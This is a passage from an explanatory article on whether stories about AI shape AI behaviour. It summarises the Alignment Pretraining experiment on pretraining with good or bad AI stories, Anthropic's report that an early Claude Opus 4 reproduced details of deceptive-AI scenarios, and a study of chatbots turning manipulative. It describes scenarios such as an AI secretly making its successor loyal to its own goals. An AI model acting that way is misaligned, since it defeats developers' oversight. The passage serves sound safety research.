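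Critics also argue that the companies' leaders would behave differently if they believed what they say. In a discussion reprinted by Zvi, the journalist Kelsey Piper replies that many people who predict mass unemployment or worse sincerely believe it, but think dealing with the consequences is somebody else's job. Her explanation seems psychologically realistic, but it isn't reassuring.

At least some of the alarm inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind is clearly not marketing. The best evidence is that some employees, who could lose something by speaking out, endorsed a bill that would pause their employers' most important work and could send their bosses to prison. These employees are few and don't speak for their companies.

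Qubit adds that people who play down the danger have interests too, since they may want to avoid slower development or stricter rules. If someone profits from a forecast, that is a good reason to check it more carefully, but it can't show whether the forecast is right, because people on both sides can profit.

### Training AI on stories about AI

Language models learn from enormous collections of text that include stories about AI uprisings, technical papers about loss of control and thousands of arguments about both. A model trained mostly on text about treacherous AI might learn that AIs behave this way and then do so itself, so warnings about AI could help cause the behavior they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

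Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, and read about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They differed only in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed, including unflattering mentions of characters such as HAL 9000.
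- The "misalignment" model read ordinary text plus invented documents about AI behaving badly, which made up about 1% of the total.
- The "alignment" model read ordinary text plus about the same amount of invented material in which AI behaves well.

The invented documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots. Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 situations and asked them to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one. They took one of the situations from *AI 2027*, where an AI called Agent-4 has to design its own successor. The model must decide whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

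They had written the invented documents around 2,671 of the questions, and kept back the other 1,503 to check whether the models had learned anything more general. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training:

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% |
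| Alignment | 9% | 6% |

Stories about good behaviour had a large effect. The "alignment" model did just as well on questions that no training document covered as on the matching questions, where its figure was 9%. This suggests that it learned something broader about how an AI should act, and not only the answers to the matching questions, each of which was covered by an average of about 2,800 training documents.

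The evidence that frightening stories do harm is weaker. The "misalignment" model chose badly only six percentage points more often than the unfiltered one on the matching questions, and no more often on the others. Its 51% doesn't show a preference for bad behaviour, since choosing at random between two options would give 50%. Removing discussion of AI made the models choose better, by 14 and 18 points. But the filter removed articles and technical papers along with stories, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm, if any, came from fiction.

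Before releasing a model, companies train it further on examples of helpful and safe answers. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same extra training, and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The "alignment" model now chose badly 9% of the time and the unfiltered model 34%, so most of the benefit remained. Even the "misalignment" model did better than the unfiltered one. Perhaps early exposure to many clear examples of bad behaviour made it easier for the later training to suppress such behaviour, in which case Terminator stories might not be so bad for an AI to learn from.

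The models with the good stories scored slightly lower on seven tests of general ability, by two to four points on average. The good stories also did not prevent a known problem in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

The results need repeating because Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, as training one such model takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. They measured how much the answers changed when they reworded the questions, but not how much they would change if they trained the same model again. A difference of six points might therefore be luck, though a difference of 36 is unlikely to be. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, or a version using models as large as those companies sell. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than behaving well for several days with internet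 access, which these models were too weak to attempt.

Anthropic reported a related problem in the safety report it published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The company said that an early version of the model sometimes hallucinated details from fictional scenarios about a deceptive AI, which Anthropic had written for an experiment. Transcripts of the experiment had ended up in the training data. This is one company's account of one model, but it suggests that the effect isn't limited to small models in a laboratory.

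Users' expectations may have a similar effect on chatbots without any training. Scientific American describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which users who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then behaved as they had expected.

Adding stories about well-behaved AI to a model's training data may be inexpensive. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last 1% of the initial training, so a company could try this on a model it had nearly finished. Some people have already started producing such stories for AI training. A team called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of them for some of the study's experiments.
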